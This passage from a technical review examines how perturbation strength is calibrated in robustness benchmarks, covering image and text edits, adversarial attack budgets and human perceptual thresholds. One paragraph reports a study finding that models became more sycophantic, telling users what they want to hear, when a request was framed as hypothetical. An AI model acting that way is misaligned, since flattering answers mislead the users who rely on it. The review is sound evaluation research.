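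Stronger edits can't reveal much about robustness when the questions are so hard that models have little accuracy to lose. On the harder of the two chemistry sets in *BRUCE*, none of the seven models got more than 21.7 percent right on clean images, and Claude Opus 4.7 got none. Five of the seven did slightly better on the edited images. All seven clean scores are multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the set had only 46 questions. A score near 20 percent would then have a standard error of about 6 points.

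On the easier chemistry set, harsh edits separated two models much more than milder ones did. GPT-4.1 and InternVL2.5-8B both scored 85.1 percent on clean images. With blur, low contrast, rotation and central cropping, GPT-4.1 averaged 80.3 percent and InternVL 84.0. Rehman and Shafique also tried cutting growing strips from one side of the image, which destroyed more information. With these edits, GPT-4.1 averaged 70.0 percent and InternVL 42.8, putting GPT-4.1 ahead by 27 points. A strong edit makes models score alike only once it has removed the information each one uses, and models may use different information.

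Models with equal scores may also give different answers. Ismailov and Asanova counted how often their models agreed, meaning that all passed or all failed. For deletions, the three models agreed 81 percent of the time with the function name intact and 67 percent with it hidden. If each model had passed at random at the average rate, they would have agreed about 62 and 32 percent of the time. They probably agreed more often than that because some problems were easier, or more familiar, for all three. But this measure counts shared passes and shared failures the same, and two failed programs may have nothing in common.

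For a sharper test, a designer can use multiple-choice questions and count how often two models choose the same wrong option on the items both get wrong. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, the models would match a third of the time. If each model always answered with one letter, they would match every time when that letter was the same and never when it was different. Shuffling the options for each item would then show whether the models share a preference for a letter or are misreading the edited image in the same way.

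## Whether a labelled strength level predicts difficulty

Within one type of edit, the labels "low", "mid" and "high" usually match the order of difficulty on average, although they are often wrong for a particular model. They are a poor guide to difficulty across types. For example, a "low" blur can reduce models' accuracy several times as much as a "high" change in brightness.

### The same label on different image edits

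That comparison comes from Saxena and colleagues, who tested 11 open-weight image-and-text models on 49 types of edit. They applied 42 types at three strength levels and the other seven as on/off edits, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on seeing the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder, professional-level questions with ten options. The main results are averages over nine models, excluding the two that reason at length before answering.

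On MMBench, low-strength glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Reducing an image to a tenth of its brightness, the high level, lowered it by 1.6. The appendix has a larger figure for darkening in the Qwen family, 4.0 points, but weak glass blur still cost those models more. Here are the average drops in accuracy, in points, for the three Qwen models:

| Edit | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
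| Upsampling (resizing by interpolation) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Solarising (inverting bright pixels) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the high level, the drop in score ranges from 0.3 points to almost 29. Turning the image upside down lowered the nine models' scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded edits caused at their highest level.

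Higher strength labels still went with larger drops on average: across the 42 graded types, MMBench scores fell by about 0.7 points at the low level, 1.9 at mid and 4.5 at high. Depending on the model, between 64 and 91 percent of the low-strength settings lowered the score by at most one point. In a later version of the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, which covers 15 models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, strength was again a weak predictor of difficulty.

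Saxena and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between how severe an edit looks and how hard it is for a model. But they set the levels by hand and report no measurements of how severe the edits look to people, so some levels may be mislabelled. Software usually produces glass blur by smoothing the image, swapping nearby pixels at random and smoothing again. In the benchmark's parameter list, only the width of the smoothing changes between levels. If the swapping stays the same, wider smoothing may hide some of the resulting damage, and the "high" images might be easier for people too. Solarising is not mild even at the low level, since it turns a white background black.

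Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models' design also matters. Most of these models cut an image into square patches, and moving pixels may disturb the patches more than changing their brightness does. Nine types of edit that warp, rotate or resize the image caused 38 of the 58 drops larger than 10 points on MMBench, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

The harm from darkening also varies between benchmarks. In *AegisBench*, no detector found anyone at the strongest low-light level, which reduces the light to 4.5 percent. Pixel values fall only to about 24 percent of the original, because image files store brightness on a curved scale. If Saxena and colleagues multiplied the stored values by 0.1, as image software usually does, their images were even darker. But *AegisBench* also adds sensor noise, and its detectors have to find small people in large scenes.

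### How much of the disorder is noise

Saxena and colleagues also checked whether stronger levels of the same edit lowered accuracy more. For each question set, they compared levels across 378 combinations of model and edit type, and counted a violation whenever the low level lowered accuracy more than the mid level, or the mid level more than the high one.

| Question set | Violations | Average rank correlation between level and accuracy drop |
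|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

If the levels were unrelated to difficulty, all six possible orders would be equally likely. Five of them are violations, so the expected violation rate would be 83 percent and the average correlation would be zero. The results on both sets are better than this, so the levels predict difficulty to some extent, though only weakly on MMMU-Pro.

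Saxena and colleagues argue that, because they fixed the random seeds, the violations reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance. Fixing the seeds makes a rerun give the same result, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing a limited number of questions.

The paper lists 869 questions for MMBench and 532 for MMMU-Pro, so one percentage point on MMMU-Pro is about five questions. Fewer MMMU-Pro questions may have counted towards the scores, because one model's clean score is 31.5 percent, which no whole number of correct answers out of 532 would give. All nine clean scores fit a total of 324 questions, which would make one point about three questions.

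As a rough calculation, suppose the true drop in accuracy for every edit type equals the MMMU-Pro average, about 0.4 points at the low level, 0.9 at mid and 1.7 at high, and that 5 percent of the 324 questions switch between right and wrong from one level to the next. The net effect of those 16 questions would vary by chance by about 4 questions, or 1.2 points, while the true steps between levels are only 0.5 and 0.8 points. The levels would then appear out of order about half the time, or two thirds if ties count as violations. (The main text excludes ties, but the table's caption describes including them.) The observed 56 percent is therefore roughly what chance would produce even if every edit got steadily harder.

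On MMBench, the steps are larger and there are more questions, so the same calculation gives only about 6 percent. The observed 30 percent must partly reflect differences between edit types. With glass blur, higher labelled levels are easier for both model families for which the appendix lists all three levels. JPEG compression has so little effect at any level that the order of its levels is mostly noise.

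Images also contribute less to accuracy on MMMU-Pro, so edits have less to remove. Removing the images lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Weak glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, which is about a sixth of the images' contribution on MMBench but nearly half on MMMU-Pro. If a model barely uses the images, its accuracy can't clearly show which edits are stronger. For Qwen3-VL-4B, images added only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and its average accuracy was slightly higher with edited images than with clean ones.

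Other benchmarks have similar exceptions. *VisMoDAl* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting how image corruption affects models, describes a case in which snow at level 4 hurt a model's written output more than snow at level 5. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested models on French text edited at two strengths. Accuracy fell with strength on average, but stronger edits did not always lower an individual model's accuracy more. The average losses at high strength were only 0.63 to 1.79 points, so small reversals are unsurprising.

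### Equal contrast, unequal difficulty

Measuring the edited images may not be enough to make different edits comparable. At level 3 in *AegisBench*, smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast, but YOLOv11 found far fewer people through the dust.

Dust was harder for all three detectors, on both datasets and at all three levels, making 18 comparisons in total. The density of the haze doesn't explain much of the difference, since the two are close on a standard measure of how much light they block (1.39 and 1.43). The simulated dust is brown instead of grey, has visible grain and varies differently across the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not determine which of these differences matters, but they propose swapping the colours while keeping everything else the same.

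Even when a perturbation has only one parameter, the same level can be harder on some images than on others. *AegisBench* sets the length of its motion blur relative to the size of the image. At level 3, the blur is 100 pixels long on one dataset and 16 on the other, although most of the people in both are roughly 32 to 96 pixels across. The detectors found almost nobody in the first dataset and between 33 and 48 percent of the people in the second.

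### Matching text edits by edit distance

*AgentDiff* tested whether edit distance works as a common scale for text perturbations, meaning that edits of equal distance have equal effects. The test used five versions of each question, none of which should change the correct answer. Two versions changed the wording, by paraphrasing the question or replacing a few words with synonyms. The other three changed the presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. The measure was how often an AI agent's answer differed from its answer to the original question. Rewording changed the answer 18.9 points more often than presentation edits did.

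Rewording might have a larger effect only because it changes more text. Paraphrases had an average edit distance of 0.48, compared with 0.08 for layout changes. The researchers therefore matched the edits by distance:

1. For each of 68 combinations of model, question set and agent design, they sorted all the edited questions into ten bins by edit distance.
2. In each bin, they kept equal numbers of reworded questions and presentation edits. If a bin held ten of one and six of the other, they kept six of each.
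3. They calculated the gap again from the edits that remained.

Matching on distance moved the average gap only from 18.9 to 19.7 points, whereas the gap should have disappeared if distance determined the effect. Matching on other measures, including embedding distance and change in length, also left a gap of about 19 to 21 points.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Matching reduced the median gap across the 68 combinations from 18.75 to 15.5 points. The average gap was 11.1 points outside the Qwen family, which implies about 40 points within it. Yet the gap was only about one point on a larger Qwen model that the researchers had held back for testing. A second AI judge rechecked 1,486 of the decisions about whether answers had changed, and by its ratings rewording had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations.

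Some of the gap may also come from faulty edits. A small 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them. If the check missed an edit that changed the question's meaning, a model that correctly changed its answer would count as inconsistent. Such mistakes are less likely in the presentation edits, which were made by fixed rules. *Brittlebench* found the opposite ordering, with paraphrases written by a language model doing comparatively little harm and sometimes improving accuracy.

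### Evidence that edit types are interchangeable

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, conclude that different edits are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 versions, combining two paraphrased prompts, two numbers of worked examples, two settings for random sampling and three noise conditions (none, spaces replaced with another character, and random strings added at both ends of the prompt).

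They then tested whether each of these choices affected accuracy. About 70 percent of the tests found no significant effect, and even the choices with significant effects explained at most about 0.5 percent of the variance. They also cite ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, in which no type of edit was consistently the hardest.

A factor that explains little of the variance can still make a meaningful difference to accuracy, because most of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the noise condition explained only about 0.1 percent of the variance, but the published sums of squares imply that accuracy differed by 3 to 4 points between noise conditions, compared with about 1 point between paraphrases. The noise condition had a significant effect on four of the six datasets, while the choice of paraphrase had no significant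 effect on any of them. These results are better evidence that the effects were small than that the edits were interchangeable.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues paraphrased the template around the questions, which leaves every fact in a question intact, while *AgentDiff* rewrote the questions themselves. Their significance tests used accuracy, which misses answer changes that cancel out, whereas *AgentDiff* counts every changed answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested models that were mostly much larger. Both papers' findings can therefore hold for the edits they tested, and neither supports treating all text edits as equivalent.

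*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) provides further evidence that different types of edit aren't interchangeable. Random changes to prompts reduced GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 6.9 percent of its original value, compared with 2.2 percent for polite wording. For Gemma-2-2B, the reductions were 36 and 19 percent. Llama-3-8B was an exception, losing slightly more accuracy with polite wording. The random edits may have changed more text, so these results don't show whether the two types would differ at equal edit distance.

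Ranking text edits by judgement may not work well either. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team sorted prompt changes into tiers, with typos and formatting near the bottom and changes of tone near the top. They expected higher tiers to affect results more on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 14 models and 26 variations, they found that effects did not clearly increase from tier to tier. The only consistent effect they highlighted was that presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic.

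This was a weak test of the tiers because it used only seven original prompts and ran each variation only four times. A yes/no score based on four answers can have a standard error of 25 points. Many models also scored close to the minimum or maximum. On the sycophancy test, changing the prompt affected scores more than repeating it, but the tiers didn't predict which changes would matter.

### What each scale can equate

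A generator parameter can rank the levels of one edit type by difficulty if it controls what makes the edit harmful and the images are similar. It doesn't show whether a blur is as difficult as a change in brightness, or whether the same blur is equally difficult on two datasets where the objects take up different shares of the picture.

Two edits matched by pixel similarity can still remove different amounts of useful information. Darkening an image by multiplying every pixel by 0.1 changes a mid-grey pixel by 45 percent of the full brightness range, while a weak glass blur mostly changes pixels near edges. Darkening is therefore the much stronger edit by pixel difference, but it was the milder one on MMBench. Designers have also matched levels using more elaborate measures of image similarity, which may track difficulty better.

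Edit distance can equate how much text is rewritten, but not how the rewriting affects the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies one measure of surface change to every family of edits but uses different cut-offs for the strength levels in each of five families, so the same level can mean different amounts of change. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares edits at equal rates, from 5 to 30 percent of words, but at a given rate one edit misspells words while another only adds fillers such as "um". Embedding distance doesn't solve the problem, since Le and colleagues found that it tracked human ratings of strength poorly. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that typos moved an instruction about five times as far as adding ambiguity did, although ambiguity can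 change the instruction's meaning more.

Two edits can also affect one measure of a model's behaviour similarly but another differently. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), replacing tokens and replacing whole words changed the generated text by similar amounts but had substantially different effects on the model's predictive confidence.

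## The dispute over attack size in adversarial image benchmarks

Adversarial image benchmarks usually test every model at one fixed perturbation strength, which is nearly always 8/255 for small colour photographs. Researchers disagree about whether this is too large and whether any single value can rank models fairly.

The attack budget is the size limit on an adversarial edit. The most common kind, called ℓ∞, limits the change to each pixel's red, green and blue values. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8, about 3 percent of the range. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. An attack may fail to find a harmful change that exists, so testers can only estimate robust accuracy, and weak attacks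 make models look more robust than they are.

Some benchmarks limit the ℓ2 length of the whole change instead. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in a photograph by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far over that budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half the brightness range, so neither rule is always stricter than the other.

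### How 8/255 became the standard

By 2017, researchers were limiting attacks to a change of at most 8 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand attacks. Their *cifar10 challenge* (2017) invited other people to attack one of these networks under the same limit of 8 that the researchers had used to train it.

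Other researchers adopted the value, sometimes with small variations, such as the 8/256 used in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019). In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert listed 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual choices for CIFAR-10 and knew of no published reasons for them. Of the 22 recent conference papers they checked, 12 reported results at only one perturbation budget.

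*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made this practice a standard. The field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which had only faced weak attacks. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every submitted model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, at fixed budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, assuming that changes of this size should not alter an image's true class.

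The leaderboard's perturbation budgets were also chosen to match those that submitted models had been trained against. This makes the comparison fair to those models, but it also makes the convention hard to change, because developers in turn train for the leaderboard's budgets.

### The objection that 8/255 is unrealistic

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that a perturbation of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect the altered images. They attacked undefended networks with AutoAttack, then trained detectors to distinguish the altered images from clean ones. The detectors measure how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains. One version uses only the image, and another also uses the network's internal activity.

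Here are their results at four budgets. "Fooled" is the share of images on which the attack succeeded, and "missed" is the share of altered images the detector failed to flag.

| Budget | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: missed, image only | ImageNet at 64 pixels: fooled | ImageNet: missed, image only | ImageNet: missed, with internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |
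| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 19.3% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 100% | 40.0% | 3.0% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 5.7% |

Detection was easier at higher resolution. At 8/255, the image-only detector missed 11 percent of altered ImageNet pictures at 32 pixels wide, 4.3 percent at 64 and 0.7 percent at 128. This is probably because each pixel can change by up to the same amount at any image size, so a picture 128 pixels wide gives the detector 16 times as many altered pixels to examine as one 32 pixels wide. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones.

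The miss rates make the image-only detector look better than it is, because it also raised many false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues report F1, a score that reflects both kinds of error. If the test had equal numbers of clean and altered images, as the scores suggest, this detector wrongly flagged about 8 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and at least a third of clean ImageNet images, which is too many for most practical uses. The version with access to internal activity is better evidence for the objection, since its false alarm rate on ImageNet was about 3 percent or less at 8/255.

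Detectability also gives no clear alternative budget. At 2/255 on ImageNet, the image-only detector does little better than guessing, while the other still catches 97 percent of altered images. A benchmark designer who wanted undetectable edits would therefore have to choose a detector first. An attacker who knew about that detector might also find changes that evade it, which the attacks in this experiment did not try to do.

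### Measuring stability without a realistic attacker

Croce and colleagues had already described a purpose for their benchmark beyond security. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and they list other uses for it, such as making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. A benchmark of this kind tests whether a model's output stays the same under the worst-case change to a picture, so it doesn't matter whether another program could detect the change.

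This is a good answer to Lorenz and colleagues as long as readers don't treat the leaderboard as a forecast of real attacks. But it depends on whether the allowed changes preserve an image's class, and a useful benchmark must also show differences between the models it compares.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the benchmark does distinguish between models trained to resist attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such models on CIFAR-10 and found robust accuracies from 0 to 67.8 percent under AutoAttack. Models without such training mostly score at or near zero.

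Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found this floor effect in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the earlier language-model paper with the same short title), which compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities. AutoAttack left nearly all the models without special training below 0.1 accuracy. For their main results, they therefore used two simpler attacks but kept the budget at 8/255, twice the RobustBench value for ImageNet. The average robustness score, measured relative to clean accuracy, was 0.20 (standard deviation 0.11) with the simpler attacks and 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03) with AutoAttack. The model rankings were fairly similar under the two methods, with a correlation of 0.64.

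Some of the extra spread probably reflects failed attacks and not robustness:

| Models | Score with the simpler attacks | Score with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to resist attacks | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, newer 600-epoch recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Under the simpler attacks, the two groups look almost equally robust. AutoAttack found harmful changes for nearly every image in the second group, so the simpler attacks had probably missed them. The first group scored higher under AutoAttack than under the simpler attacks, which is odd because a stronger attack at the same budget should lower the score. AutoAttack may have run at its usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, in which case both the attack and the budget changed.

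The alternative was to keep AutoAttack and reduce the perturbation budget. Lorenz and colleagues' figures suggest this would work on CIFAR-10, where an attack at 1/255 fooled their undefended network on 56 percent of images. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, an attack at only 0.5/255 still fooled the network 98 percent of the time. That budget is less than one step on the 0–255 scale, so an ordinary image file could not store the change. The full AutoAttack suite may not be informative at any practical budget for undefended ImageNet models, though Lorenz and colleagues tested only one network design.

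### Changes that alter the true class

One principled upper limit on the perturbation budget is the size at which an edit can change an image's correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an edited image an invariance-based adversarial example if the edit changes the correct label but the model keeps its old answer.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for edits that change which digit people see in images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Researchers commonly used budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 for MNIST, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar-looking training image of a different digit and used it to alter the original within the budget. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the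 labels agreed on a new digit.

| Budget | Successful edits, automated | Successful edits, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A benchmark that keeps the original labels at these budgets rewards models for ignoring edits that change how people label the image. One of the tested models had a proof that it would give the original label for at least 87 percent of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the automated edits at 0.4, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade edits, it agreed with the human labels 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer even when people would now label the image differently.

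For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which larger changes than benchmarks usually allow altered the apparent class. A change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The standard budgets are a quarter of the first size and about a third of the second. That gap is reassuring, but these examples don't establish the smallest change that would work.

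How large a change can be before it alters what an image shows also depends on the image and the kind of change. Random noise of 16/255 doesn't affect what a person sees in an image, while a carefully designed change of the same size can turn one object into another. A single budget may therefore exclude some harmless changes and include some meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could classify an image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

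### The distance between classes

The data also limits the budget. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel value. The picture halfway between them is within 0.1 of both, so at a budget of 0.1 a robust classifier would have to label it both a cat and a dog. The budget must therefore stay below half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that, below this limit, there is a classifier that labels every image in the data correctly under any attack within the budget.

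They measured the distances in four training sets, leaving aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images:

| Images | Typical budget | Half the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.106 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.369 |

All four budgets pass. For German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.07. Half of that, the limit for a budget, is barely above 8/255, so a budget that is well below the limit on one dataset can be close to it on another.

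A perturbation budget can pass this test and still be unsafe. The test's limit for MNIST is 0.369, yet people relabelled 21 percent of the automated edits made at 0.3. This can happen because the calculation uses only images in the dataset, and the edited digits were recognisable pictures that the dataset did not contain.

The distance between classes also doesn't show how difficult a budget will be for real models. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes led to different robust accuracies. Benchmark designers can use class separation to rule out a budget that is too large, but not to choose among the smaller ones.

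### Why the ranking depends on the budget

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. At each budget, it shows the share of images that would need a larger change to make the model wrong. The ranking of two models can depend on the budget. If one model fails on half its images after tiny changes but withstands larger changes on the rest, while another fails on every image at the same moderate size, the second has higher robust accuracy at small budgets and lower robust accuracy at larger ones.

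Risse and colleagues prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse arbitrarily as the perturbation budget changes. For any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, they can construct data and two classifiers so that the first beats the second at every budget on one list and loses to it at every budget on the other.

They found reversals in real models too. These are the robust accuracies of small CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways:

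| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin method with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin method for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255 and last at 8/255. At 8/255, it trails the next-lowest method by one point, which means little, but it trails the robust-loss network by 19 points, which is much more substantial.

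One reason the curves cross is that resistance to large changes often lowers accuracy on clean images. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) points out that choosing a budget implicitly means choosing between robustness and accuracy. A model trained for a large budget may start with lower accuracy but lose it more slowly as the changes grow. Training can also overfit to one budget, so that models resist changes up to that size but little further. Risse and colleagues saw possible signs of this in two curves that bent near the training budget.

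Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 published defences, using AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets per test. Under the ℓ2 rule, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Each test used 1,000 images, so some of these moves may be between models with nearly equal scores, but others involve large gaps. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model leads another by 71.1 to 58.9 percent, but the order reverses at larger budgets.

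The ℓ∞ results are weaker evidence against the convention. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models that changed order beyond the standard ℓ∞ budget, so most of the reordering under ℓ∞ probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy affects the ranking more.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Fixed budgets are still the norm. Scionis and colleagues describe AutoAttack at a single budget as the established method, and use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet as their reference points. Some researchers also test a second budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for its main experiments and repeats them at 8/255, where accuracy shifts somewhat but the trends hold.

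Estimating a whole curve now takes less computation. Scionis and colleagues do it with as few as 4,000 passes through the model per image, while AutoAttack can need more than 7,000 for a single budget. To rank models without choosing a budget, they divide the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust model in the comparison for each image. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 model above that led by 12 points at the standard ℓ2 budget trails the other by about one point, 59.5 to 60.4 percent.

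This index still involves a judgement about perturbation strength, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the ideal curve reaches zero. That range is not capped at the size where an edit can change the true class. A designer with evidence about where labels start to change could end the average there. The index also does not show whether a model is more robust at small or large budgets, and Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

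## Strength limits taken from human observers and real-world data

Experiments with people can show how strong a perturbation can get before people can no longer do the task, and measurements of everyday conditions can show how strong similar perturbations usually are. Neither depends on the models under test, so a designer can set the strength levels in advance and justify them.

### Noticeable, annoying or impossible

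Suppose someone adds more and more noise to a photograph of a car. At some point a viewer notices the noise, later finds it annoying, and eventually can't tell that the picture shows a car. These limits can lie far apart, and each requires a different question:

| Limit | Question for the viewer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Which of these two pictures is the original? | Testing edits that nobody would see |
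| Annoying | How much worse does this picture look? | Judging picture quality |
| Task lost | What does this picture show? | Setting the maximum strength in a same-output test |

A designer who stopped at the first limit would leave out most of the rain, blur and darkness that drivers cope with every day.

Ratings of how bad a picture looks don't show directly whether people can see the edit. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) used pictures that people had already rated for damage, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (the worst in the collection). Five observers then made 1,500 choices between an original and its edited version. At a rating of 0.44, they picked out the edited one 75 percent of the time, which means many edits rated well above zero were hard to see. The researchers also tested six automatic measures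 of image distance, and none had human-like thresholds for all the changes tested, which included rotation and a change of lighting.

### Measuring when people notice an edit

The observers in that experiment saw 20 strengths chosen in advance. This method wastes trials, because a perfect score at one strength shows only that the threshold is somewhere below it. In a staircase procedure, the experimenter weakens the edit after a right answer and strengthens it after a wrong one. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all of the observer's earlier answers to choose the next strength. King Smith et al. (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, describe the steps:

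1. Give each possible threshold a probability, based on earlier experiments.
2. Show an edit at the most probable threshold.
3. Multiply each threshold's probability by the chance that an observer with that threshold would have given the answer just received.
4. Repeat with the updated probabilities until the trials run out.

For example, suppose the observer's threshold is low, medium or high, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. The observer sees an edit of medium strength next to the original. Observers with low, medium and high thresholds would choose correctly 95, 75 and 55 percent of the time. After a right answer, the probabilities of a low, medium and high threshold become 32, 50 and 18 percent. After a wrong answer, they become 5, 50 and 45 percent. A wrong answer changes them more because a right answer may be a lucky guess.

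In this example, medium stays the most probable threshold after either answer, so the next trial would use the same strength. In simulations, King-Smith et al. got more precise estimates by using the average of the distribution instead of its peak. Both versions assume that the observer's threshold stays the same, but it may change as the observer gets tired.

Dolhasz and colleagues used QUEST in their study of brightened and darkened objects. They divided their 120 observers into 20 groups and gave each group 15 photographs, with at least 20 trials per photograph. The average thresholds, estimated from 41,725 answers, were −0.25 and +0.23 exposure stops. One stop halves or doubles the brightness value, so people reliably noticed an object once it was about 16 percent darker or 17 percent brighter.

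Thresholds were lower for bright and highly textured objects, so the same edit can be visible in one photograph and invisible in another. The researchers showed observers which object might differ, so people who had to find the change themselves would probably need a stronger edit.

Dolhasz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the thresholds so that they wouldn't have to measure them for every new photograph. They give its average error as 0.11 stops, but their results table labels the same figure as a mean squared error. If the table is correct, the typical error is about 0.34 stops, which is more than the average threshold.

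### Measuring when people can no longer do the task

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that a change which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a vision system's either. About 2,000 people looked for cars in photographs with eight types of edit. To put the edits on a common scale, the researchers defined visual change as

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

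Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information a person could extract from the edited picture, as a share of what they could extract from the original. It relies on statistical models of natural images and human vision. Visual change ranges from 0, when the edit has removed none of this information, to 1, when it has removed all of it.

For frost, the experiment gave a limit of 0.84 for answering correctly and 0.91 for giving the same answer as on the original image. A system passes the correctness test only if it is at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals.

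The limit depends on the type of edit, so a designer can't apply the frost limit to blur. Hu and colleagues give the example of a heavily blurred car with a visual change of 0.985. They write that people have no trouble recognising it, although ResNet-50 got it wrong.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 14 types of corruption and 7,718 participants. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as a type of animal or vehicle. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. The researchers collected about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for the originals.

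Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point. For noise, the turning point was at a visual change of about 0.8, while other corruptions had different turning points and slopes. A designer could use the turning point as the maximum strength for a same-output test. The turning point would probably be higher if people had more than 200 milliseconds to look.

Shen and colleagues summarise robustness as average accuracy over the whole scale, from 0 to 1. Their published scores imply that people averaged 81 to 84 percent under frost, glass blur and median blur, compared with 43 to 53 percent for a standard ResNet-50.

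They also measured how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers by dividing the scale into 40 equal bins and counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered between 33 percent (motion blur and glass blur) and 59 percent (brightness). Almost all of its Gaussian noise images had a visual change above 0.5. As a result, one ResNet-50 trained on stylised images beat a variant on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but scored lower than the variant over the full scale.

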